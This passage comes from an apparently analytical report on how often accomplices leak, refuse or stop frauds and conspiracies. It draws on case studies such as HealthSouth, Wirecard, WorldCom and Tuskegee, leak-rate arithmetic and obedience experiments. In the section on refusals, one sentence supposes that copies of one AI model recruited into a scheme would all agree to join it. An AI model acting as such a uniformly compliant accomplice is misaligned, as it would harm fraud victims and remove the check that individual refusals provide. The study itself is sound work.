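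Regulators moved slowly. On 9 March a California official passed on part of Secrist's story to the SEC's Los Angeles office. The SEC lawyer who took the report recommended that, if the informant could not supply details, the SEC wait to inspect the company until the following year, when more staff would be available. Nobody typed his memo for a week, and his superior, who was off sick, first saw it on 26 March. Garrett defended the staff by saying that the official had not mentioned fake policies, but the memo did record an allegation of overstated assets from someone who might have been a company officer.

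Investors reacted faster. Dirks interviewed employees, some of whom confirmed the fraud, and discussed what he heard with clients. Five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities. Within two weeks the share price fell from $26 to below $15, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading on 27 March. Three young employees then volunteered details to the auditors. California's insurance department seized the life insurance subsidiary on 30 March, although its examiner had not yet found any fake policies. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 5 April.

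Secrist may have been an accomplice. He had joined the life insurance subsidiary in 1970 and knew its methods in detail, but he told Dirks he had left because he would not go along with the fraud. He counts here as another insider.

It is also uncertain how much sooner the fraud ended because of his leak. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) likewise found that each year's fraud required a larger one the next year unless cash came from elsewhere. But Equity Funding had other sources of cash. It had drawn only $50.5 million of a $75 million bank credit, and Levin was trying to buy an insurer with $1.6 billion in assets, perhaps to hide the shortfall in Equity Funding's own assets. With luck he might have kept the fraud going for another year or two, at the expense of more lenders and shareholders.

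### HealthSouth

HealthSouth ran rehabilitation clinics and surgery centres from Birmingham, Alabama. Senior officers compared each quarter's real results with what Wall Street expected and told the accounting staff to make up the difference. The Department of Justice's *Five HealthSouth Officers Charged with Conspiracy to Commit Wire and Securities Fraud* (2003) describes "family" meetings where the staff discussed how to fill the "hole" with false entries, which they called "dirt". They made thousands of these entries across more than 1,000 facilities and forged documents to show the auditors.

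*The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2004) contains the sworn account of Diana Henze, a vice president of finance at the company. In 1998 she noticed that earnings jumped when she reran the quarterly figures. The assistant controller, Ken Livesay, gave her an innocent explanation, which she accepted at first. When earnings jumped again in 1999, he admitted that the explanation could not account for the change. She told him, and then the controller, Bill Owens, that she would not take part in any wrongdoing. Owens replied that innocent people would lose their jobs if the company missed its targets.

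That autumn Henze filed a complaint with the compliance department and explained how to find the suspicious entries. Kelly Cullison, who ran the search, found large sums but had no access to the supporting documents. She passed the complaint to her superior, who later told her the matter was resolved. According to a member of the committee, the chief financial officer had instructed him to placate Henze. Livesay soon moved to another post, and two other people got his old job. Owens told Henze he couldn't give it to her because she would not do what "they wanted me to do".

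Unlike most people who refuse, Henze also reported the fraud, with instructions for tracing it. But her complaint went up a chain of command that led back to the people committing the fraud. They didn't need her cooperation, because other people were making the entries. By the SEC's figures, HealthSouth went on to overstate its pre-tax income by $365 million in 2000 and $425 million in 2001. Employees also had a fraud hotline, but the Los Angeles Times' *Exec Calls HealthSouth Hot Line a Joke* reports that Weston Smith, a former finance chief, testified that it was a joke because the people answering it reported to the chief executive, Richard Scrushy.

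Accomplices with more power could at least limit the fraud. Michael Martin, the finance chief from 1997 to 2000, testified that he had threatened several times to leave and that his threats had persuaded Scrushy to lower the company's earnings forecasts. Lower forecasts reduced the amount of earnings they had to fake. The treasurer, Leif Murphy, apparently quit as soon as he learned of the fraud, and the others continued it without him.

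Pressure on HealthSouth grew in 2002. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts. In August, HealthSouth announced that a change in Medicare billing rules would cost it $175 million a year. Members of the House committee later called the announcement a ruse to bring the company's reported earnings closer to its actual earnings. The SEC opened an inquiry that autumn, and a plan to take the company private failed.

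Smith went to prosecutors in March 2003. He had been finance chief from August 2001 to August 2002, according to the charges in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*. Owens, who was by then finance chief, agreed to record his conversations with Scrushy. The chairman of the House committee's hearing credited the new certification rule with making one or more finance chiefs reconsider. But the Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003) announced on 19 March that Smith had agreed to plead guilty to offences including false certification. The rule had not stopped him from signing, though it may have made him more afraid of having done so.

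None of the other accomplices is known to have gone to the authorities in at least seven years, but by 3 April, 15 days after the announcement, eight people had pleaded guilty or agreed to. By October there were 15, including all five people who had ever been finance chief. Smith confessed early but still received 27 months in prison, the longest sentence in the case up to that point, as *Ex-HealthSouth CFO sentenced* (2005) reported. Scrushy denied involvement, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, but a judge in a civil case later held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

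HealthSouth is the only one of the twelve frauds that clearly ended mainly because of an accomplice. Even then, the SEC was already investigating and the finance staff were running out of places to hide false assets. Smith and Owens may have spared investors anywhere from a few months to a few years of further fraud. HealthSouth avoided bankruptcy, unlike Equity Funding and WorldCom, which suggests that some of the company's value could still be saved.

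### Madoff

None of Bernard Madoff's accomplices is known to have told the authorities anything before his money ran out. The 2008 financial crisis led his clients to ask for about $7 billion back, but he had only a few hundred million dollars left. On 10 December he told his two sons, who worked in another part of the firm, that the investment business was a lie. They contacted the authorities through a lawyer, and FBI agents arrested him the next morning.

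Madoff's sons were insiders, and their report led directly to his arrest. However, he had told them that he planned to give himself up about a week later, after paying out some of the remaining cash to employees, relatives and friends. Their report may have saved that cash, but it shortened the fraud by no more than a few days.

Outsiders had been warning the SEC about Madoff for years. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer wanted to copy Madoff's returns, concluded that they were mathematically implausible, partly because the market did not contain enough options for the strategy Madoff described. He first wrote to the SEC in 2000, and in 2005 he sent it a long list of warning signs titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". The SEC's inspector general later counted six substantive complaints about Madoff, beginning in 1992.

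The SEC came closest to catching Madoff in 2006. He gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that held shares for brokers, and expected them to discover within days that the shares he claimed to own weren't there. The investigators were suspicious but never obtained the records that would have shown this. His two programmers, who briefly refused to cooperate that same year, had proof of the fraud but told no one outside the firm.

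Frank DiPascali, the lieutenant who had negotiated with the programmers, pleaded guilty in August 2009, eight months after the fraud had ended. He testified against his former colleagues and helped prosecutors work out who had done what.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a card payment processor based near Munich. It reported large profits from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East that supposedly handled payments where Wirecard had no licence, and it claimed that banks held the proceeds in trust. Much of this business and €1.9 billion of the cash seem never to have existed.

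Early in 2018, members of Wirecard's finance team in Singapore told Pav Gill, a company lawyer, that a manager was showing colleagues how to invent transactions. Gill brought in an outside law firm, which reported evidence of forgery and false accounting in May. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer and later one of the main suspects in the fraud, then took control of the inquiry, and it stalled. Gill left under pressure in the autumn, taking copies of many documents. His mother contacted journalists, and the material reached the *Financial Times*, whose reporters had been asking questions about Wirecard for several years.

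The newspaper published its first story based on the documents in January 2019. Singapore's police raided Wirecard's offices there within days, but German authorities treated the company as a victim. The financial regulator, BaFin, banned new short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months, then filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists on suspicion of market manipulation. Wirecard denied the allegations, and many investors believed the company.

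In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published further internal documents, which suggested that much of the partner business was fake. Under pressure from shareholders, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify most of the profits in question. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, which had approved its accounts for years, then refused to sign the latest set because it could not confirm the €1.9 billion. The company filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020.

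Wirecard collapsed just over two years after the Singapore staff went to Gill, and about 17 months after the first story based on his documents. In those two years it joined the DAX, Germany's main share index. In 2019 it raised €900 million in a deal with the Japanese investor SoftBank and €500 million from a bond issue. It owed about €3.5 billion when it collapsed, so roughly 40% of that debt may date from after the leak.

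Gill's leak shortened the fraud, because without his documents KPMG would probably not have examined the partner business when it did, and Wirecard might have lasted a good deal longer. But at least two rounds of disclosures and two audits had to follow before the fraud ended. Oliver Bellenhaus, the head of a Dubai subsidiary, was the accomplice who helped prosecutors most, but he gave himself up in July 2020, after the insolvency. Markus Braun, the chief executive, has denied taking part in the fraud.

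### A stricter count

The count changes considerably if an insider must have *stopped* the fraud rather than merely exposed it.

| Ended mainly through | Cases | Clearly ended early | Possibly ended early | Ended or exposed late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accomplice | 1 | – | HealthSouth | – |
| Another insider | 6 | Theranos, Wirecard | Equity Funding, WorldCom | Olympus, 1MDB |
| An outsider | 2 | Volkswagen | Enron | – |
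| Lack of cash | 3 | – | – | Madoff, Parmalat, Satyam |

Insiders clearly stopped two of the twelve frauds, or five if all the doubtful cases are counted. Accomplices clearly stopped none and possibly stopped one, or two if Secrist is counted as an accomplice.

Theranos is the best example of a leak that stopped a large fraud. The company had raised more than $700 million and was still selling unreliable blood tests to patients when former employees spoke to a reporter and to federal regulators. It had money left and no obvious reason to stop. But more than a year passed between the first serious internal complaint, which an employee made to the founder in 2014, and effective action.

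At Olympus and 1MDB, by contrast, the disclosures came after most of the fraud was over. Olympus executives had spent two decades hiding old investment losses, and by 2010 they had written most of them off by overpaying for acquisitions and advice. The disclosures in 2011 led to convictions and a new board. At 1MDB, nearly all of the roughly $4.5 billion that American prosecutors say went missing was gone before journalists published the leaked documents in 2015. Those documents still helped governments recover a large part of the money.

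WorldCom is harder to classify. Its internal auditors found billions of dollars in false entries in mid-2002 and continued their review after the finance chief asked them to delay it. But the company had about $30 billion of debt, its share price had collapsed, and the SEC had been asking questions since March. The auditors may have ended the fraud only a few months early. Journalists and short sellers who drew attention to Enron's accounts may also have only hastened its end, since lenders would probably have stopped trusting those accounts before long.

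Whether Wirecard counts as a fraud ended by a leak depends on how soon after the leak the fraud must end. If the limit is one year, only Theranos still clearly counts.

### How fame skews the count

This list of famous frauds almost certainly exaggerates how often insiders expose fraud. If insiders exposed 17% of frauds, the share that employees had of external discoveries in the class-action sample, a random draw of twelve would include seven or more such cases only about once in 700 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. A more likely explanation is that a lone employee standing up to a powerful boss makes a good book or film, so these cases become better known than frauds that an analyst uncovers in a spreadsheet. The list also omits frauds that were never discovered.

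By contrast, the list understates how often insiders stop frauds early. Frauds usually take years to grow large enough to become famous, so early refusals and complaints failed in almost every case on the list.

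## Does each added accomplice make a scheme more likely to leak?

Each added accomplice probably makes a scheme a little more likely to leak. The usual arithmetic overstates the effect because it assumes that accomplices decide independently and that somebody acts on the first leak. Among known frauds, those with several perpetrators last just as long as those with one, but these data cannot show how large the effect is because they leave out frauds that nobody found.

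### The arithmetic of leaks and refusals

Suppose that *N* accomplices all have the same leak rate, *p*, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One accomplice stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *p*. All of them stay silent for a year with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*). Therefore:

chance of at least one leak within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

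If each of 20 accomplices had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak would be 33.2% within one year and 86.7% within five. A 21st accomplice would raise those figures to 34.6% and 88.0%. The leak rate matters far more than one extra person. If it were 0.2%, the chance of a leak among the same 20 people would be only about 4% within one year and 18% within five.

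Refusals follow similar arithmetic, except that organisers face most of the risk once, when they recruit. If a scheme needs 20 particular people and each refuses with a probability of 10%, all 20 agree only about 12% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). But this protection depends on the refusers being irreplaceable, and it shrinks quickly when the organisers have a few spare candidates who could do any of the jobs:

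| Suitable people available for 20 posts | Chance of filling every post |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12% |
| 21 | 36% |
| 22 | 62% |
| 25 | 97% |

Refusals stop more schemes when the jobs are specialised. If each of the 20 posts has only one possible substitute, who can do no other job, the organisers have 40 candidates but still fail 18% of the time.

Replacing refusers is also riskier if some of them talk. Suppose the organisers have an unlimited supply of candidates, but one refuser in five reports the approach to someone who acts on it. These reports would stop 36% of schemes before the organisers filled all 20 posts, whereas no schemes would be stopped if every refuser kept quiet.

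These figures assume that each accomplice decides independently. If all 20 always give the same answer, as copies of one AI model might, the chance that they all say yes is 90% rather than 12%.

### An attempt to measure the leak rate

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* is in Grimes's 2016 paper *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which examines whether a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer could have stayed secret. He assumed that conspirators try to conceal what they are doing, that each has a small, constant chance of giving it away, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak ends the conspiracy.

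Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above. He calculates the chance that somebody leaks in a given year, *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, then treats *φ* as a continuous rate, so that the chance of failure by year *t* is 1 − e^(−*φt*). For 20 people with a 2% leak rate, this gives 28% after one year and 81% after five, rather than 33% and 87%. The gap grows for huge groups, because *φ* cannot exceed 1. He calculated that a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would take 3.68 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. With the same leak rate, the formula above gives 1.8 years.

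Five weeks later Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) of a different error, which affected groups whose size changes over time. He had multiplied the elapsed time by the current year's risk instead of adding up the risk from every year. As a result, the calculated chance that a conspiracy had already leaked could fall as its members died. For one group of 5,000 people, it peaked at 38% after 29 years and then declined. This is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again, and in the corrected curves the chance only rises. The results for groups of constant size, on which Grimes had based his main conclusions, did not change.

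Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for spying on internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. The third was the use of unsound methods at the FBI's forensic laboratory, where at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts gave misleading testimony. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, exposed the problems.

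| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensic errors | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for the lowest leak rate, *p*, that fit this assumption. He called the results lower bounds, but if a conspiracy leaked unusually early, its chance of exposure by then would have been less than 50%, and its true leak rate could be below his figure.

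He then used the lowest rate, to favor the conspirators. At that rate, a conspiracy can keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years with up to 2,531 members, for ten years with up to 1,257, and for a century with up to 125. He writes in the abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". But at the lowest rate, 1,000 people have only about a 4% chance of exposure in ten years, compared with 89% at the FBI rate.

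We can't learn much about an ordinary fraud from either rate. For 20 accomplices over five years, the chance of a leak would be 0.04% at the first rate and 2.4% at the second. If those figures were right, the number of accomplices would hardly matter in any fraud with a few dozen.

### Who was counted

These rates are so low mainly because Grimes counted many people who knew nothing. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff. The 6,700 is the modern officer corps of the whole US Public Health Service, although the Tuskegee study mainly concerned its much smaller venereal disease division. The 500 is the modern staff of the FBI's forensic department. Grimes acknowledged that these counts were too high but chose them deliberately, because a larger group implies a lower leak rate. The first two rates therefore nearly match only by coincidence, since both depend on arbitrary headcounts. Counting only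 the 28 hair analysts would make the FBI rate about 0.44% a year, 18 times as high. At that rate, a group of 20 people would have a better than one-in-three chance of leaking within five years.

Even that correction doesn't produce a leak rate for accomplices. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022), a philosopher's critique of Grimes, cites M Dentith's objection that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Whitehurst had taken no part in the fraud he revealed, and Snowden said he had discovered wrongdoing rather than joined it. In this report's terms, they were closer to bystanders or unwitting participants, and no accomplice is known to have leaked in the three cases.

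Another problem is that all three secrets came out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 schemes with 20 accomplices each and a true leak rate of 0.1% per accomplice per year, and that each scheme ends after ten years and cannot be discovered afterwards. About 18 leak, after 4.8 years on average. An analyst who knew only about those 18 would count one leak for every 97 person-years of secrecy and estimate a leak rate of 1%, ten times the true rate.

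Grimes recognised this bias but thought that his inflated headcounts more than made up for it. That may be true of his three cases, but nobody knows the size of either error. Hagen counters that the Tuskegee study lasted 40 years, which, on Grimes's own headcount, shows that a secret shared by thousands of people can survive for decades. But one case doesn't show that this is common. Hagen also accepts that, all else being equal, a larger conspiracy is more prone to exposure.

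### Tuskegee

The Tuskegee study is a better test of another assumption, that one leak is enough to stop a scheme. The Public Health Service began the study in 1932 in Macon County, Alabama, with nearly 400 Black men who had syphilis and about 200 who did not, many of them sharecroppers. According to The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, which is told through interviews with Peter Buxtun, who exposed the study, officials told the men only that they had "bad blood". The researchers offered free meals, minor remedies and burial expenses in exchange for permission to perform autopsies. Many of the men underwent painful spinal taps.

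By 1943 penicillin could easily cure syphilis, but the researchers withheld it because they wanted to see how the disease progressed untreated. Officials were upset when a doctor who had never heard of the study gave one of the men penicillin.

The officials deceived the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study but did not hide it from other doctors. A medical journal carried reports on the study every couple of years. Few readers objected. One who did, a Detroit doctor, wrote to the Public Health Service in 1965 and got no reply, according to EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study*. Decades later, an official at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), quoted by the broadcaster KEYT, said that American medicine had "completely accepted" the study.

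Buxtun joined the Public Health Service in San Francisco in 1965, where he traced people with venereal disease and persuaded them to get tested so that doctors could treat them. He heard about the Alabama patient from a colleague in the coffee room, then phoned the agency now called the CDC and asked for whatever it had on the study. It sent him about ten reports. He wrote his own report comparing the study with the Nazi medical experiments prosecuted at Nuremberg. He showed it to his boss and said it was for William Brown, who ran the service's venereal disease work, and his boss asked him to "forget my name" when they came to fire him.

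In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to Brown to ask whether anyone had told the men what the study was. Brown drafted a reply saying that they were volunteers who could leave at any time, but apparently never sent it. In March 1967 he summoned Buxtun to Atlanta, where John Cutler, an assistant surgeon general who was deeply involved in the study, berated him and insisted that the men were volunteers. Buxtun read aloud from one of Cutler's own reports, which said the men would not have taken part without the offer of burial expenses. Cutler denied writing it.

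Buxtun wrote again in November 1968, warning that an all-Black study was "political dynamite". This time Brown convened a panel of outside experts, who decided in 1969 to let the study continue. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reports that agency leaders repeatedly rejected Buxtun's calls to treat the men.

Journalists were slow to listen too. A group including Bill Jenkins, a Black epidemiologist at the Public Health Service, sent an editorial condemning the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but Hagen recounts that nothing happened. Buxtun, who had left to study law, described the study to two reporters over pizza, and one told him they just wanted to eat. In 1972 he told Edith Lederer, a young Associated Press reporter, and showed her the documents that evening.

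Lederer passed them to her colleague Jean Heller. The government refused to talk to Heller about the study until she found the published reports through a public library (Breed 2022, *Tuskegee syphilis exposé at 50*). Her story appeared on 25 July 1972. By then at least seven of the men had died directly of syphilis and another 154 of heart disease. The government halted the study nearly four months later, began treating the survivors, and eventually paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit.

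The disclosure did cut the study short, since the 1969 panel had let it continue and the last participant lived until 2004. But it came 40 years after the study began and almost six years after Buxtun's first letter. None of the known objectors seems to have worked on the study, so this was not a case of an accomplice leaking. The objectors had the information but lacked someone willing to act on it.

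The other two cases were similar. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997. Before Snowden, telephone technician Mark Klein and NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had all raised the alarm about NSA surveillance, with little effect. Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Yet when Grimes restated his model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, he still assumed that a single leak is enough.

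The formula can also account for ignored leaks. If only one leak in five leads to action, the effective annual leak rate for each of the 20 accomplices falls from 2% to 0.4%. The chance of exposure is then about 8% within one year and 33% within five, which is about the same as the one-year risk if every leak led to action.

### When one person's silence affects another's

People's leak rates differ, but differences within a group barely change the formula's result. If ten of the 20 accomplices would never talk and the other ten have a leak rate of 4%, the chance of a leak within five years is still 87%. Differences between groups matter much more. Suppose that in half of all schemes none of the 20 accomplices would ever talk, while in the other half each has a leak rate of 4%. The average is again 2%, but only 49% of the schemes leak within five years.

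The second pattern is more realistic, because accomplices in the same scheme often share a boss, a source of money and a fear of prison, and because careful organisers choose reliable people. Madoff's fraud fits this pattern. If 14 accomplices had known about the fraud for its last ten years, and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak would have been 94%. None is known to have leaked. Either their leak rate was much lower than 2%, or the same things kept all of them quiet.

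An extra insider can make a leak less likely if each insider expects someone else to speak. Choo, Grimm and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game (*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, 2019). One player proposed how to divide a pot of money, and only that player and one or two insiders knew how much it held. Outsiders could reject an offer that seemed unfair. Insiders had a selfish reason to reveal that a pot was small, because outsiders might otherwise reject a reasonable offer, but insiders who revealed that a pot was large could only have been acting for the outsiders' benefit.

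Close to 60% of insiders revealed the size of the pot when nobody else could. When a second insider could also reveal it and altruism was the only motive, the share dropped to 20%. If two such insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), so the outsiders would have been better off with one insider than with two. The share did not drop when speaking was in the insiders' own interest, and two of them deciding independently would reveal the pot 84% of the time.

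The game involved no boss, no prison sentence and no real wrongdoing, so its percentages don't carry over to fraud. But the contrast between the two motives suggests that adding accomplices may make a scheme only slightly more likely to leak when speaking up brings them just a clear conscience, but much more likely when it brings a reward or a lighter sentence.

### Group frauds last as long and cost more

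If each added accomplice made a leak much more likely, frauds with more perpetrators should be shorter. The 2026 survey of fraud examiners by ACFE shows no sign of this:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 12 months | $55,000 | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | 12 months | $125,000 | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | 12 months | $324,000 | $27,000 |

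The equal durations are weaker evidence against the leak formula than they seem, because most frauds end for other reasons, such as an audit or a tip from a customer. Suppose those other causes alone would give a median duration of 12 months. Three accomplices with a leak rate of 2% each would shorten it to about 11 months, which could easily be too small a change to detect in survey data. With a leak rate of 20% each, the median would fall to about six months, which would be hard to miss. The figures are therefore evidence against a very high leak rate but are compatible with one of 2%.

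A high leak rate is still possible if groups are also better at hiding their frauds. Many companies require one employee to approve another's payments, which stops a lone thief but not two people working together. ACFE suggests that larger groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass such controls. The same ability could prolong their frauds by about as much as the risk of leaks shortens them.

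ACFE's focus on each examiner's largest case could also hide a real difference. If an accomplice reported a group after two months, the group would have had little time to steal, and its fraud would be unlikely to be any examiner's largest case. The sample would therefore tend to leave out group frauds that leaks had stopped early, making group frauds look longer and costlier than they typically are. Also, if investigators caught only one member of a group, the examiner may have reported the case as the work of a lone perpetrator.

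A more basic problem is that the durations of known frauds leave out schemes that were never detected. In the example of 100 schemes that each end after ten years, tripling the number of accomplices from 20 to 60 would raise the share that leak from 18% to 45%, but the average time before those leaks would fall only from 4.8 years to 4.5. Adding accomplices would therefore greatly increase the number of known schemes but barely change how long they had lasted. Durations of known price-fixing cartels are hard to interpret for the same reason.

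Frauds by three or more people cost almost six times as much as frauds by one. Some of that gap may arise because large opportunities need more people, and more senior ones. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, against $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. Still, when a group fraud comes to light after the usual 12 months, the victim has typically lost far more than to a lone thief. Even if extra accomplices add some risk of a leak, organisers may find the risk worth taking.

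### Crimes with a better record of successes and failures

Successful terrorist attacks are public, so studying terrorist plots partly avoids the problem of undetected cases. *Temporal sequencing, incident sophistication and terrorist outcomes* examined 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. Plots with more participants were more likely to succeed, according to *More plot participants, greater rate of attack success*, a summary of the research by START, an American terrorism research centre. Plots that needed more preparatory acts were more likely to fail, and those with shorter preparation succeeded most often.

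The results for preparation fit the leak formula, in which risk grows with time, but the result for participants contradicts its simplest prediction. Larger groups may have had more skill and money, which would hide any extra risk of a leak. The data probably also miss many plots that ended unnoticed because someone refused to join. Committed extremists may also be much less likely than accountants to inform on each other.

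Surveys that ask people about their own offences come closer to covering undetected crime. *An empirical examination of the group hazard hypothesis* (2026) used self-reported delinquency from several countries to compare 11 types of offence committed alone and in groups. The police were more likely to detect the group offences. Parents and teachers were more likely to find out about some kinds of group offence but less likely to find out about others. This is the most direct evidence that having accomplices increases the risk of detection. However, juvenile delinquency is very different from corporate fraud, and the police may notice a group because it is more conspicuous rather than because one of its members talks.

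## Why do most accomplices stay?

Accomplices probably leak so rarely because at every stage going along seems easier than leaving, even to people who think the scheme is wrong. Each request is only a little worse than the one before, a superior vouches for it, and accomplices could lose their jobs if they refuse. After a few months, reporting the scheme would also mean confessing to a crime. Two accountants at WorldCom, the American telephone company whose fraud ended in 2002, faced these mounting pressures.

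### Two accountants at WorldCom

Betty Vinson and Troy Normand worked in general accounting at WorldCom's headquarters in Clinton, Mississippi. One of the company's main expenses was line costs, the fees for leasing parts of other companies' networks. In 2000 the telecoms industry was in a downturn and line costs were rising relative to revenue, according to a University of New Mexico case study. That October, WorldCom was about to report lower profits than Wall Street expected. The accountants' superiors told them to cut the reserves set aside for line costs by $828 million, which would raise reported profit by the same amount. Vinson and Normand objected because nothing justified the cut, but they then made the entries.

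Vinson and Normand both considered resigning. Vinson drafted a letter and took her concerns to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, according to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Accountants Take Stand in Ebbers Trial*. Sullivan compared WorldCom to an aircraft carrier with planes in the air and asked them to stay until the planes had landed. He also assured them that they had done nothing illegal and said he would take responsibility. Both stayed. Vinson earned more than her husband, and her family got its health insurance through her job.

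The next quarter was no better, and they cut the reserves again. By early 2001 little was left to cut. WorldCom then began recording line costs as capital assets, according to the SEC's complaint against the two accountants. An ordinary expense reduces profit immediately, but a company can spread the cost of an asset, such as a building, over many years, so relabelling the line costs kept most of them out of the current quarter's expenses. Around this time WorldCom promoted Vinson to director and gave her a raise. Over six quarters she kept making false entries, each time hoping it would be the last, and helped falsify at least $3.7 billion in profits, according to the magazine CFO. She later testified that she had pulled some of the numbers "out of the air".

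Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit and also reported to Sullivan, found the entries in the spring of 2002. Her team, reviewing WorldCom's capital spending, noticed large sums that did not match any approved project. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the review, but she carried on. BTW Media attributes the team's success to getting access to the ledger and continuing despite resistance. In June, Cooper and a colleague asked Vinson for the documents behind the entries. Vinson said she had made many of the entries and had no documents for them. The controller, David Myers, then admitted that the entries could not be justified. WorldCom disclosed the false profits on 25 June and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

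Vinson confessed to federal officials in a hotel room the day before the announcement. She hoped they would treat her as a witness, but prosecutors charged both her and Normand. The two pleaded guilty in October 2002, as CBS News' *2 More WorldCom Execs Plead Guilty* reported. They later testified against Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive. Ebbers received 25 years in prison and Vinson five months, according to the Las Vegas Sun. Normand received probation.

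Vinson made the entries despite her conscience. She taught Sunday school, objected to the first request and worried about every later one, but she told the court she had felt she would lose her job if she refused. Sullivan's reassurance probably mattered too, because it let her treat the first entries as an exception that someone more senior had approved.

In October 2000 she could have reported one set of false entries, which she had made under protest. A year later, she would have had to confess to several. Each new quarter added only a little to the trouble she was already in, but stopping meant facing all of it at once. Cooper also worked under Sullivan, but her position was much better because she had made no false entries and it was her job to find them.

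Organisers can avoid some objections by dividing the work so that few people see what it is for. The young women who invented application forms at Equity Funding apparently did not know they were helping a fraud. But someone has to combine the work, and the people who do, like Vinson and Normand, usually know enough to object, so the organisers need some other way to keep them.

### How people respond to an unethical request

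At WorldCom, authority, pay and guilt all encouraged accomplices to stay. Psychologists have tried to separate these influences by asking people to do something plainly wrong when refusing would have almost no consequences for them. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, describe a request they made to students in the Netherlands and later, in much the same form, in Palermo.

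In the Palermo version, a researcher told each student that in an earlier study he had cut people off from all sensation for 24 hours. Participants had become anxious and depressed and had hallucinated, and he had refused to release some who asked to leave. He now wanted to repeat the study for 72 hours. He admitted that he was worried, but said that his career mattered more to him than another person's safety. He then told the student to write an enthusiastic message to recruit other students, which had to include a word such as "exciting" or "superb" and could not mention the dangers. He left the room for two minutes to let the student think. The students did not know that the study was fictitious.

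In the Dutch experiment, the 149 students could also report the researcher to an ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and posting it in a mailbox. Of the 149, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the psychologists described the situation to 138 other students, only 4% thought they would obey.

The Palermo experiment measured only whether students obeyed or refused. It varied the circumstances, with 100 students in each group:

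| Situation | Refused |
|---|---|
| The student faced the researcher alone | 21% |
| The researcher mentioned that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| The student had just refused another unethical request | 42% |
| Helping would also mean attending a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Two other students refused in the same room | 76% |
| The student only imagined the situation | 86% (predicted) |

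Of the students who faced the researcher alone, 79% did as he asked. Most went along simply because a person in charge expected them to. Fear and money can't explain it, because he had already paid them €4, the consent form said they could withdraw without losing it, and they had no career to protect or earlier wrongdoing to hide. None of those who agreed tried to sabotage the message by writing something discouraging.

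The students who imagined the situation may have predicted more refusals partly because being asked "What would you do?" suggests that something is wrong. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on surveys that ask employees whether they would report a fraud. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of methods for studying whistleblowing, warns that the factors that predict whether people intend to report do not necessarily predict whether they do.

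Inconvenience led to more refusals than conscience alone. The prospect of long meetings raised the refusal rate from 21% to 59%, although the danger to other students was the same. One participant considered the research valuable and refused only because of the meetings. Fraudsters who make cooperation easy and well paid, as Madoff did when his programmers rebelled, may therefore prevent many refusals that would have looked principled.

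The 42% figure suggests that small first steps can also make people more likely to refuse. Before these students met the researcher, a professor asked them to testify falsely that a colleague had defamed him. The psychologists excluded the five who agreed. The rest then refused the researcher twice as often as students without this practice. By contrast, Vinson and Normand at WorldCom objected and then gave in, which may have made it harder for them to refuse in the next quarter.

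The presence of two students who openly refused had the largest effect, more than tripling the refusal rate. Hearing about an absent student's refusal made no statistically significant difference. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo point to a similar pattern in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 65% went to the maximum voltage, compared with 92% of those who had first watched someone else do so and 10% of those who had seen others rebel. Refusals can therefore be strongly correlated, which gives organisers good reason to approach people one at a time and keep any refusal quiet.

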